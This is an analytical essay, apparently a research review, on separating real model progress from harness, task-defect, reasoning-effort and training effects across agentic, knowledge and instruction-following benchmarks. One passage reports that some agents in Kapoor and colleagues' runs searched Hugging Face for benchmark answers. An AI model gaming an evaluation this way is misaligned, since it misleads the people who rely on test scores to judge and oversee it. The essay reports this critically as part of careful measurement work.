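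The corrections removed cases in which a good answer failed. In ten tasks the prompt displayed line breaks as code, so an agent that copied the email text faithfully got no credit. Another task asked the agent to move a meeting to a time that broke a rule in the same prompt, and counted a correct refusal as a failure. To measure the effect, Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 on both versions of the test. This makes it possible to divide up the rise from 43% to 97.7%:

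| Result | Score | Point gain | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as published in 2024 | 43% | – | – |
| GPT-4, run again on the original tasks | 49% | 6 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4, on the corrected tasks | 57% | 8 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5, on the corrected tasks | 97.7% | 40.7 | 3.47 |

The change of model accounts for about three quarters of the rise measured in points, or 86% measured in log-odds. Styles and Miller don't explain the first 6 points, which may come from the new harness. On the corrected tasks alone, the score rose by a factor of 1.7. They say completion on the corrected test roughly doubled, which is true only compared with the old 43%.

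Some of the remaining gain could be memorisation. The tasks and answers have been on the code-sharing site GitHub since 2024, and there is no secret set of tasks to check against. Styles and Miller therefore advise treating the gain as an upper limit on real progress. But the errors that disappeared look like errors of skill. Older models sometimes sent emails to a placeholder address copied from a tool's documentation, while the 2026 models almost always look up the right address.

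The price of a given level of performance fell much further than the failure rate. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 70.7% of the tasks at about $0.003 each, roughly a hundredth of the cost of GPT-4, which scored lower. Styles and Miller estimated these costs from the length of the text and ignored discounts for repeated prompts, so the ratio is approximate. The best performance has not become cheaper. Fable 5 cost about $0.36 per task, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo at $0.31.

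### Newer models that scored no higher

The best score on WorkBench rose steadily, but scores within individual product lines did not. GPT-5 completed 84.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 completed 60.0%, 70.4% and 78.6%, and only GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5, with 94.9%.

The 24-point drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, which scored 60.0%, is hard to explain by chance. WorkBench generates ten similar tasks from each template, so its 690 tasks carry less information than 690 unrelated ones would. But even if only the 69 templates count as independent, the drop is more than three standard errors, while the 6-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is less than one. Effort settings may have caused the drop. Styles and Miller don't report any, and if they left each model at its default, a model that does little reasoning by default would score low for that reason alone.

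Google's Gemini Flash models show a smaller reversal. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations on 120 professional tasks, each consisting of five assignments, or levels. An agent had to pass one level to reach the next, and levels it never reached counted as failures. The harness, Hermes-Agent, saves notes from earlier tasks to use in later ones. In the first trial, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed a level learned which part of the marking scheme it had missed and could submit once more.

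| Model | Levels passed, first trial | Levels passed, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.00% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.33% | 33.67% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.17% | 30.67% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than 3.7 in both trials, and in the first it used 64% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A rough estimate from the pass rates at each level, assuming the 120 tasks are independent, gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the 4.2-point drop in the first trial and 4.5 points for the 3.0-point drop in the second. Either drop could easily be due to chance. The 10.2-point rise from 3.6 to 3.7 in the second trial is the only change between successive models that exceeds two standard errors. The results are therefore consistent with a real improvement from 3.6 to 3.7 and no clear change from 3.7 to 3.8.

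Even these error estimates are probably too small. Zhao and colleagues ran each model through all the tasks in a single sequence, once per trial, so a useful note or a bad habit from an early task could affect many later ones. The harness also affected scores more than the model generation did in the first trial. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 18.67% of levels with another harness, OpenClaw, 6.7 points below its score with Hermes-Agent.

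On SWE-bench Verified, the size of a decline depended on the harness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSPEX*, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 at high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the last of which was their own:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | AgentSPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Change in points | −1.2 | −6.8 | −0.2 |

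With 500 tasks, the standard error of each change is about 2.7 points if the runs are independent. Two of the three changes could easily be due to chance, but the drop of 6.8 points is about 2.5 standard errors. Live-SWE-agent was the best harness for the older model and the worst for the newer one, as one would expect if its prompts were especially suited to Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues argue that harnesses that mix prompts with program code are sensitive to model changes, but they have an interest in this explanation because AgentSPEX separates prompts from code. The older model's 78.0% also averages a published result with a rerun, so the two models' results are not perfectly matched. A better test would adapt Live-SWE-agent to Opus 4.6 and run it again.

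A fixed harness can thus bias results towards the model its designers had in mind. If several harnesses show the same gain, this bias is less likely to explain it. Here none of the three showed that Opus 4.6 was better, so there is no sign of progress between these two models on this test, and only one harness suggests a real decline.

### How faulty tasks hide or invent gains

An old task set can also contain errors that matter more as models improve. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although its creators had reviewed the tasks extensively before release. In 16 tasks, the tests did not match the instructions. Twelve relied on software packages or web content that later changed, and eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one defect. The repaired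 version is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents, each a combination of model and harness, on both versions. On the caffe-cifar-10 task, the average pass rate rose from 5.0% to 69.2% after repairs to the instructions, tests and resource limits. The agents were the same, so this rise doesn't measure progress in the models. But the faulty version could have hidden such progress, because a new model that had learned to do the task would still have failed it almost every time.

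On a task called overfull-hbox, the error instead raised scores, and the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. A broken setup had left the grading program without a correct answer to compare with, and the program accepted outputs that the repaired version rejects. A model could therefore have gained points for wrong work.

Pass rates rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. If the other 61 tasks are unaffected, the score on the whole test rises by a net 4.2 points or so, with five tasks contributing 3.4 of them. Anyone who compared an old model's score on version 2.0 with a new model's score on version 2.1 would mistake that increase for progress between models.

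The ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, gained over 7 points more than the overall trend predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost ground. Buchanan and colleagues note that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones, which weak agents seldom solve even when the tasks work properly. Faulty tasks therefore tend to hide the progress of strong models more than that of weak ones, so the measured gain from a weak older model to a strong newer one may be too small.

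### Time limits and reasoning effort

Over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time, which affects comparisons between harnesses. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's harness, Codex, than in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

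The same could happen between generations. If a newer model works faster, it will finish more tasks within a fixed time limit, even if the older model could have solved the same ones with more time. Speed is useful, but rerunning the tasks at a single time limit can't show whether the newer model is only faster or can also do harder work.

Giving a model more time to think does not always improve the result. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 agent runs, costing about $40,000, with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of runs, whereas written reasoning had greatly helped GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

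The finding is limited because Kapoor and colleagues varied the effort for only three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which are now old. For the two Claude models, "high" effort meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens. Newer models with larger budgets may behave differently. Still, comparing two models at maximum effort may be unfair to the older one, which might have done better with less.

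The logs of these runs also showed that some agents searched for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, and that one harness leaked data into an airline customer-service test. Kapoor and colleagues discarded that harness's results. If a newer model is better at finding published answers, its higher score in a rerun with the same tools will look like a gain unless someone reads the logs.

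### Improvement during a single run

Most agentic tests score only the final result, but *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measures how quickly agents improve while they work. The benchmark has 134 tasks in fields such as science, software and formal mathematics. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit its work repeatedly to get scores or other feedback. The model's parameters stay fixed, so "learning" here means using what happened earlier in the run.

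The average of the best scores so far, S, depends on the time t spent on the tasks:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

Smax is the highest score the model approaches, tmid is the time it takes to reach half of that score, and β determines how steeply the score rises. A newer model can improve through a higher Smax, a shorter tmid, or both.

To compare generations, ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 had similar first-attempt scores, averaging about 7 points out of 100. It defined learning speed as the points gained in two hours, which grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A line fitted to the leading models shows learning speed doubling roughly every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their previous best, though newer models did not consistently submit more often.

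Similar first attempts reduce the advantage of prior knowledge but don't remove it, because a model may know things that become useful only after the first feedback. The trend also rests on a small selection of tasks and on two harnesses, Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for the rest. The choice of measure also makes progress look fast. Suppose an old model rises from 7 points to 10 in two hours and a new one rises from 7 to 31. The new model's gain is eight times as large, but the final scores differ by 1.4 in log-odds, less than half the gain from GPT-4 to Fable 5 on WorkBench. The gain also can't keep doubling, because the maximum score is 100 points.

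Results on all 134 tasks help to separate speed from ability. GPT-5.5 passed GPT-5.4's twelve-hour score in under four hours. It led by 36.8 to 29.7 after two hours and by 48.4 to 39.3 after twelve, so its lead grew from 7.1 to 9.1 points. If GPT-5.5 were only faster, we would expect its lead to shrink eventually as GPT-5.4 caught up. However, ByteDance Seed notes that GPT-5.4 was less available later in the experiment, which may have held its score down.

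Luck is an unlikely explanation for improvement within a run. In a separate experiment on 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run, but 36.1 when it started afresh every two hours and kept only the best of six attempts.

### Instruction-following and knowledge tests

All of these reruns use mainly agentic tests. The closest equivalents for instruction following and knowledge are Artificial Analysis's series of results on IFBench and AA-Omniscience and Epoch AI's series on GPQA Diamond. Each organisation applies its own procedure to successive models, although thinking time may still differ. Nobody has broken down a gain on these tests the way the GPT-4 reruns allow for WorkBench.

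The need may be smaller for knowledge tests, because a question with a written answer involves no tools or environment that can break. Limited evidence suggests that the harness matters less too. AgentSPEX (Wang et al.) tested GPT-5 on the same 216 physical chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro in three ways. The model scored 82.9% with plain written reasoning and 84.7% and 86.6% in two agent setups, but these differences could be due to chance.

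Agentic reruns also give some indirect evidence about instruction following. GPT-4 scored low on WorkBench in 2024 partly because it failed to write its actions in the required format. Structured interfaces have since removed that error without any need for the model to improve. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' web tests, the prompt told agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but withheld it because it was unsure, so following the instruction cautiously lowered its score.

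## Training experiments that separate the three kinds of score

A new model generation usually differs from the old one in several ways. Running the same tests on both shows how much a score changed, but not which difference caused the change. To find out, researchers take one model, train it further on one kind of task or change one setting, and give it the same tests before and after.

Most of these experiments use small open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have. Larger models may show effects in the same direction, but there is little reason to expect effects of the same size. For knowledge, much of the evidence comes from comparing existing models of known size, because few researchers can afford to train very large models just to test their factual recall.

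### Why factual knowledge depends on size

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but its parameters must store the year a particular bridge opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls such facts incompressible. If a founding year could be any year from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about log₂(525), or 9 bits, and better training can't reduce that. Earlier experiments that Li cites found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. A model that stores b bits per parameter needs at least F/b parameters to store F bits of facts.

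Li used this relation in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The method starts with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li removed the ambiguous ones, which left 1,311. Some ask when a museum or university was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's research field and one of their works. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models of increasing size answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion does not.

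Li then fitted a line to the results of 93 open-weight models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With A for accuracy and N for the number of parameters, the line and its inverse are

- A = α log₁₀(N) + β
- estimated N = 10^((A − β) / α)

Accuracy rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size (4.8 points per doubling), and size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among these, total parameter count predicts accuracy better than the number used per token, as one would expect if the facts are spread over the whole model.

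The estimates for individual models are rough. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the calibration models have about a trillion parameters or more, so estimates for the largest models extend the line beyond most of the data.

Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. The table shows how much open-weight models' scores on several tests rose per month, with size held constant. The models' developers reported the scores on the established tests.

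| Test | Models | Points per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 |
| Li's questions | 100 | +0.13 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 |

A model of unchanged size would gain about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and almost nothing on the two tests of plain facts. This helps to explain why scores on different "knowledge" tests diverge between generations. Better training can raise scores on tests that need reasoning without a larger model, whereas recall improves mainly when the model grows. Contamination and training aimed at popular tests could also account for some of the rise on GPQA Diamond, and the SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models.

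The data don't rule out slow progress in storing facts. At a fixed model size, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy on Li's questions runs from −0.04 to +0.33 points per month. At the upper end, accuracy would rise by about 4 points a year, and a new model could match the recall of a year-old model with a little over half as many parameters. That is still far slower than the trend Li tested against, in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every 3.5 months.

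The method warrants caution. Two outside readers, who write as Sturb and LawrenceC, checked an earlier version and found that the scoring did not match its description and that the estimates for leading models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. The revised version has no penalty. Li reports that changing the penalty hardly affects the fit of the line but can change a developer's estimates by a factor of two or three, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single estimate. Li is the only author and says that an AI coding agent did the planning, experiments and writing under spoken direction.

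### Training text and the limits of the size comparison

A model's size limits how many facts it can hold, while its training text determines which facts it can learn. For places and institutions with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name in 73% of cases and the right founding year in 47%. For those with pages in five editions or fewer, they did so in 30% and 26% of cases. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give its opening year. In a subset of 78 questions, views of the English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with how often models answered correctly. A new generation of models could therefore do better on some facts solely because its training text is different.

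Comparisons within a single series of models also show knowledge rising with size. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) gave 15 models the MMLU test twice, once asking for an immediate answer and once asking for written reasoning first. They treat accuracy on immediate answers as a measure of knowledge and the change after reasoning as a measure of reasoning. Immediate accuracy rose by 25.6 points, from 53.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 79.5% for the 32-billion one. Reasoning lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 3.9 points and raised the larger model's by 1.5. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, immediate accuracy rose by 46 points, while the effect of reasoning rose by little more than one point.

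Yang and colleagues conclude that size benefits knowledge more than reasoning. However, part of the contrast follows from the way they measure it. If K is the share of immediate answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and o the share of right answers that it spoils, then

effect of reasoning = c(1 − K) − oK

As K rises, fewer wrong answers remain to correct, so the first term shrinks unless c rises fast enough. The largest Llama model corrected 38.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.2% of its right ones, while the smallest corrected 29.4% and spoiled 52.6%. The largest model clearly reasoned better, but the net effect barely differed between the two.

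Comparing models of the same size separates the two abilities better. QwQ, a Qwen model built for reasoning, has 32 billion parameters, like the largest ordinary Qwen model in the study. When answering immediately, QwQ scored 77.7% and the ordinary model scored 79.5%. With written reasoning, QwQ reached 85.6% and the ordinary model 81.1%. The two models may differ in other ways, but the result is what we would expect if reasoning training improves the use of stored knowledge without adding to it. The effect of written reasoning also depends on the subject. On average across the 15 models, it raised accuracy by 19 points in mathematics and lowered it by 3 in political science.

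Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They ran 16 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks, which they divided into those that mainly test knowledge and those that mainly test reasoning. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose with size more consistently than reasoning scores did. They caution that larger models also differ in architecture, data and post-training, so the pattern doesn't prove that size is the cause.

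Wang and colleagues found that more recent families tended to score higher on knowledge as well as reasoning, which seems to conflict with Li's finding of almost no improvement over time at a fixed size. The tests may explain the difference. Several of the knowledge benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used are multiple-choice exams in science and medicine, on which a model can gain by ruling out bad options. Li's questions mostly ask for one obscure fact without offering options.

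### Why a newer model can score lower on facts

On Li's questions, scores rose and fell across successive releases of both Claude Opus and GPT-5. If recall depended on size alone, scores would rise with each larger model and otherwise stay level. Claude Opus rose from 51.1% for version 4 to 73.5% for version 4.6, then fell to 67.6% for 4.7 and 61.9% for 4.8. GPT-5 scored 75.8% without thinking mode, the releases from 5.1 to 5.4 scored between 68% and 72%, and GPT-5.5 reached 82.6%.

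The formula estimates that Opus 4.8 has 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of its estimate for Opus 4.5, but Li does not believe the models shrank. The later Opus versions decline to answer far more often, and the test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The effect is clearest in the Sonnet line, where the score fell from 72.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51.1% for its successor, Sonnet 4. The share of fifth-tier questions that the model declined to answer rose from 15% to 85%.

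Most of that 21.5-point drop probably comes from a change in post-training, but the scores aren't enough to prove it. A model that declines to answer may know the answer, or it may not know and have learned to say so. The older model's correct answers show only that a similar model knew the facts. Settling the question would require getting Sonnet 4 to guess at the same questions.

Li also compares models' mistakes to tell whether a new release is a new model. When two models are both wrong about an obscure fact, they rarely give the same wrong answer unless they share training. Variants that share parameters gave the same wrong answer on roughly 30% to 55% of the questions that both got wrong. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the share was 89%, though on only nine questions. This overlap fits both Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update and the model's tiny gain on GPQA Diamond.

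The share was below 10% for GPT-5 and 5.1, and for each of the next three steps up to 5.4, which is about as low as for models from different companies. Version numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much of the model changed, and these releases may be separate training runs. However, each pair had only 11 to 48 shared mistakes, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough to check whether the models were trained separately.

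### How thinking helps a model recall facts

Thinking time can also raise a model's knowledge score without the model learning any new facts. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking mode and found an average gain of 2.3 points. Accuracy rose in only 18 of the 30 pairs, and the changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benefit was greatest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the most obscure ones, where the model probably had no stored answer to retrieve.

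*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined why reasoning would help a model answer a question that involves no steps, such as someone's date of birth. The study used two Gemini models and a Qwen model in which reasoning can be switched on or off. Switching it doesn't alter the parameters, so any change in score has to come from how the model uses what it has stored. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was correct. On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled this rate for Qwen3-32B in some cases. Questions that involved several steps didn't benefit noticeably more than simple ones, which suggests that the gain comes from better recall.

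In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of factual questions. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the extra length seems to matter. Each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. The benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined, and filler never worked as well as real reasoning.

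The content of the reasoning explains much of the remaining gain. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model had written while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, as measured over many samples. Recalling facts this way can also mislead the model, because reasoning that contained an invented fact was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

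The 5.6-point gain from filler text exceeds the 2-point difference between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience. The tests and models are different, but the comparison shows that a change in thinking time could easily be mistaken for new knowledge. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect when they only asked models to reason step by step. Knowledge scores rose for 9 of 16 models, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Their models and tests differ from Gekhman's, so we can't tell whether the instruction or the type of question explains the smaller effect.

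### Training on mathematics and obeying constraints

Thinking can have the opposite effect on instruction-following tests. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added constraints, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese. A program checks the constraints separately from the solution. The researchers then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on mathematics alone.

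The training took several forms. In one, the model learned to imitate worked solutions that a stronger model had written. In another, it went through reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer. Some models had both in sequence. A final version of reinforcement learning added a reward of 0.1 for enclosing the reasoning in the proper markers. These are the results for the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model:

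| Training | All constraints met | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Worked solutions | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning with format reward | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Across the four models and four kinds of training, the share of answers that met every constraint fell in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was the smaller general-purpose model trained with the format reward, where the share rose by about one point. The consistency of the declines is stronger evidence than most of the individual drops, because with 420 problems the standard error of a difference is around 2 points. Only three declines, all in the table above, exceed two standard errors.

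The cause may be that the reward depends only on the final answer, so training can change a model's habits in ways that break constraints such as a ban on commas without lowering the reward. All four models were already poor at obeying constraints, with starting scores between 9% and 16%, so we can't tell from these results how much a well-trained commercial model would lose.

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning was partly responsible, because it puts more text between the constraint and the answer. They trained another small model with different limits on output length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it met all constraints in 19.05% of cases and averaged 28.73% in mathematics. With about 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.29% and 39.82%. The difference in constraint-following is slightly less than two standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

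Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning had a clearer effect. It raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-32B met all constraints from 43.81% to 59.29%, but lowered the share of mathematics problems it solved correctly from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model was evidently able to obey many of the constraints it had broken without the repetition.

### How step-by-step prompts affect attention

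The same conflict appears without training. Li, Yu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step before answering the prompts in IFEval (*When Thinking Fails*, 2025). Scores fell for 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the comparison, lost only 0.4 points. If this difference is typical, the problem is smaller for leading models than results from small models suggest.

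Li and colleagues read through the answers and found that reasoning helped with some constraints, such as producing valid JSON (a structured data format) or using a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when the model planned the content carefully but broke a word limit, or added a helpful translation to an answer that had to be in one language.

They also measured how strongly the model's attention focused on the constraint. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that affects how much that token influences the new one. The researchers averaged these weights over the words that express the constraint while the model wrote its answer, with and without reasoning. The average was usually lower after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was larger on average when reasoning led the model to break the constraint.

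Part of that drop is unavoidable because the attention weights at each step add up to one, so a long passage of reasoning leaves less for everything before it. The larger drop in the failed cases is better evidence that attention matters, but it is still a correlation, since the experiment didn't test whether raising attention on the constraint would make the model obey it.

Fu and colleagues found that models tended to break more constraints when they reasoned for longer, while Li and colleagues found no meaningful link. Harder mathematics problems need longer reasoning and also leave more opportunities for mistakes, which could produce a link in MathIF even if length did no harm. However, when Fu and colleagues forced one small model to keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, its compliance declined on easy problems too. Longer reasoning may therefore reduce compliance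 in mathematics, where it can run to thousands of tokens, but matter much less for the shorter tasks in IFEval.

### Whether the conflict is permanent

Better reasoning and obedience conflicted in these training runs, but they may not always do so. If the cause is that mathematics rewards ignore constraints, developers can also reward models for meeting constraints, as Pyatkin and colleagues did. Even the small format reward in MathIF, which covered only the markers around the reasoning, coincided with the 7-billion-parameter model regaining 4 of the 5.5 points it lost under plain reinforcement learning.

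Reasoning can also help when the model uses it to check its answer. Li and colleagues let models review their first response and revise it if necessary. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% on IFEval without step-by-step reasoning, 57.7% with it, and 74.3% with a review. Reviewing helped less with complicated instructions, and two of the weakest models did worse with it. Another approach used a trained classifier to decide which prompts needed reasoning, and recovered about two thirds of the loss that reasoning had caused for Llama 3 8B.

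*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether six open-weight models followed constraints on their reasoning and on their final answers. The models followed 57.3% of the constraints on the answer but only 15.6% of those on the reasoning. Training on suitable examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the reasoning constraints from 11% to 27%. This is further evidence that instruction following improves when developers train for it, though the score remained low.

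Published scores for leading models are also evidence against a fixed conflict between reasoning and following instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer thinking modes, yet leading Claude models scored far below GPT-5.5 on IFBench. If strong reasoning inevitably made models break constraints, we would expect both companies' models to have the same weakness. The gap more likely reflects what each company chose to train for.

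Model size also matters less for following instructions than for factual knowledge. On MathIF, Qwen3-4B met all constraints in 44.05% of cases, more than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Qwen3-14B did better than Qwen3-32B. A new generation can therefore improve at following instructions without more parameters, and adding parameters doesn't guarantee improvement.

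### Reinforcement learning with tools

Training for agentic tests applies reinforcement learning to tasks with tools, and a program scores the outcome of each attempt. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes actions more likely if they came from attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative. If every attempt fails and gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks the model already solves some of the time, and it can raise the success rate quickly without teaching new facts.

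To compare generations, we need to know whether the improvement carries over to other environments. A model might learn general habits, such as reading an error message before trying again, or it might learn the quirks of the tools it practised with. The only way to tell is to test it on tools that were not used in training.

### One training run, three different results

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *The Reasoning Trap*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks from a set called SynTool, following a published recipe called ReCall, which uses GRPO to teach a model to reason before it calls a tool. They then tested the resulting model, ReCall-7B, on instruction following and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark whose tools and scenarios were not in the training set.

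They also wrote a test with 296 requests that a model can't fulfil without a specific tool, and withheld that tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both cases is to say that the necessary tool is missing. A second language model judged whether the response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

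| Measure | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn tool use | 13.6% | 23.5% | +9.9 | +0.67 |
| IFEval | 62.4% | 59.8% | −2.6 | −0.11 |
| ComplexBench, instructions with several parts | 60.8% | 59.4% | −1.4 | −0.06 |
| Invented tool use, no tool available | 34.8% | 90.2% | +55.4 | +2.85 |
| Invented or wrong tool use, irrelevant tool available | 54.7% | 100.0% | +45.3 | – |

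The same training raised an agentic score, left instruction following about where it was, and made a serious error, invented tool use, far more common. The drop on IFEval is less than one standard error on its 541 prompts, so it could easily be due to chance. The agentic score's rise from 13.6% to 23.5% would be about two and a half standard errors on a test with 200 tasks. Invented tool use rose from about 103 of 296 requests to 267, which is well beyond chance.

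The BFCL result shows that some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tools, though the model still failed most of the tasks, with a score of 23.5%. The training and the test were also fairly similar, since both involved calling functions, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better at editing a software project or working in a terminal. A more demanding experiment would train a model in several kinds of environment and test it in a kind that the training left out.

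The instruction-following result fits the view of Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis that this skill rarely improves as a by-product, but one run with a 7-billion-parameter model is only weak support. None of the five measures tests factual recall, so the run can't show what happened to the model's knowledge.

### Where the invented tool calls came from

A benchmark that always supplies the right tools would record the gain from this run but miss the invented calls. To find out which part of the training caused those calls, Yin and colleagues repeated the run with the same data and rewards, but without requiring the model to reason before each call. When no tool was available, the rate of invented tool use then rose only from 34.8% to 41.4%, compared with 90.2% after the standard training. They conclude that the reasoning step is more closely associated with the problem than reinforcement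 learning in general is.

However, the model also learned more with reasoning, as its reward on SynTool rose from 0.22 to 0.45 with reasoning but only to 0.28 without it. Some of the difference in invented calls may therefore come from the larger change in behaviour rather than from reasoning itself. Comparing the two models at the same reward would better separate these explanations.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the model invented tool use only because it had practised tool calls too much. Yin and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Invented tool use still rose steadily as the model's mathematics improved. Training with one narrow goal can therefore worsen behaviour in situations that the training never included.

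The problem is hard to fix afterwards. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses reduced invented calls but substantially lowered performance on the original tasks. A developer might avoid this trade-off by including tasks with missing tools in the first round of training and rewarding the model for saying that a tool is missing, though these experiments didn't test that.

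Results from newer models suggest that reasoning doesn't inevitably cause the error. Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on invented tool use in 5.4% of the requests without tools, compared with 34.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't have a thinking mode. When an irrelevant tool was available, their error rates were similar, at 56.8% and 54.7%. Switching thinking off reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 56.8% to 36.2%, so thinking still made the error more common in that model. For Qwen3-32B, the same switch made a difference of only 4.1 points, which could be due to chance.

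## Statistical studies of one ability or several

In the training experiments, a model could get better at using tools while its instruction following stayed about the same. Yet across hundreds of released models, scores on very different tests tend to rise together. A model that does well on science questions is usually good at programming too. Several researchers have used statistics to estimate how many separate abilities explain these scores, and whether agentic, instruction-following and knowledge tests measure different ones.

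### Finding patterns in a table of scores

These studies start from a table with one row per model and one column per test. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 43% | 55% | 27% |
| X | 61% | 65% | 29% |
| Y | 59% | 75% | 51% |
| Z | 77% | 85% | 53% |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In this table, instruction following correlates at 0.93 with each of the other tests, and knowledge correlates with agentic performance at 0.72.

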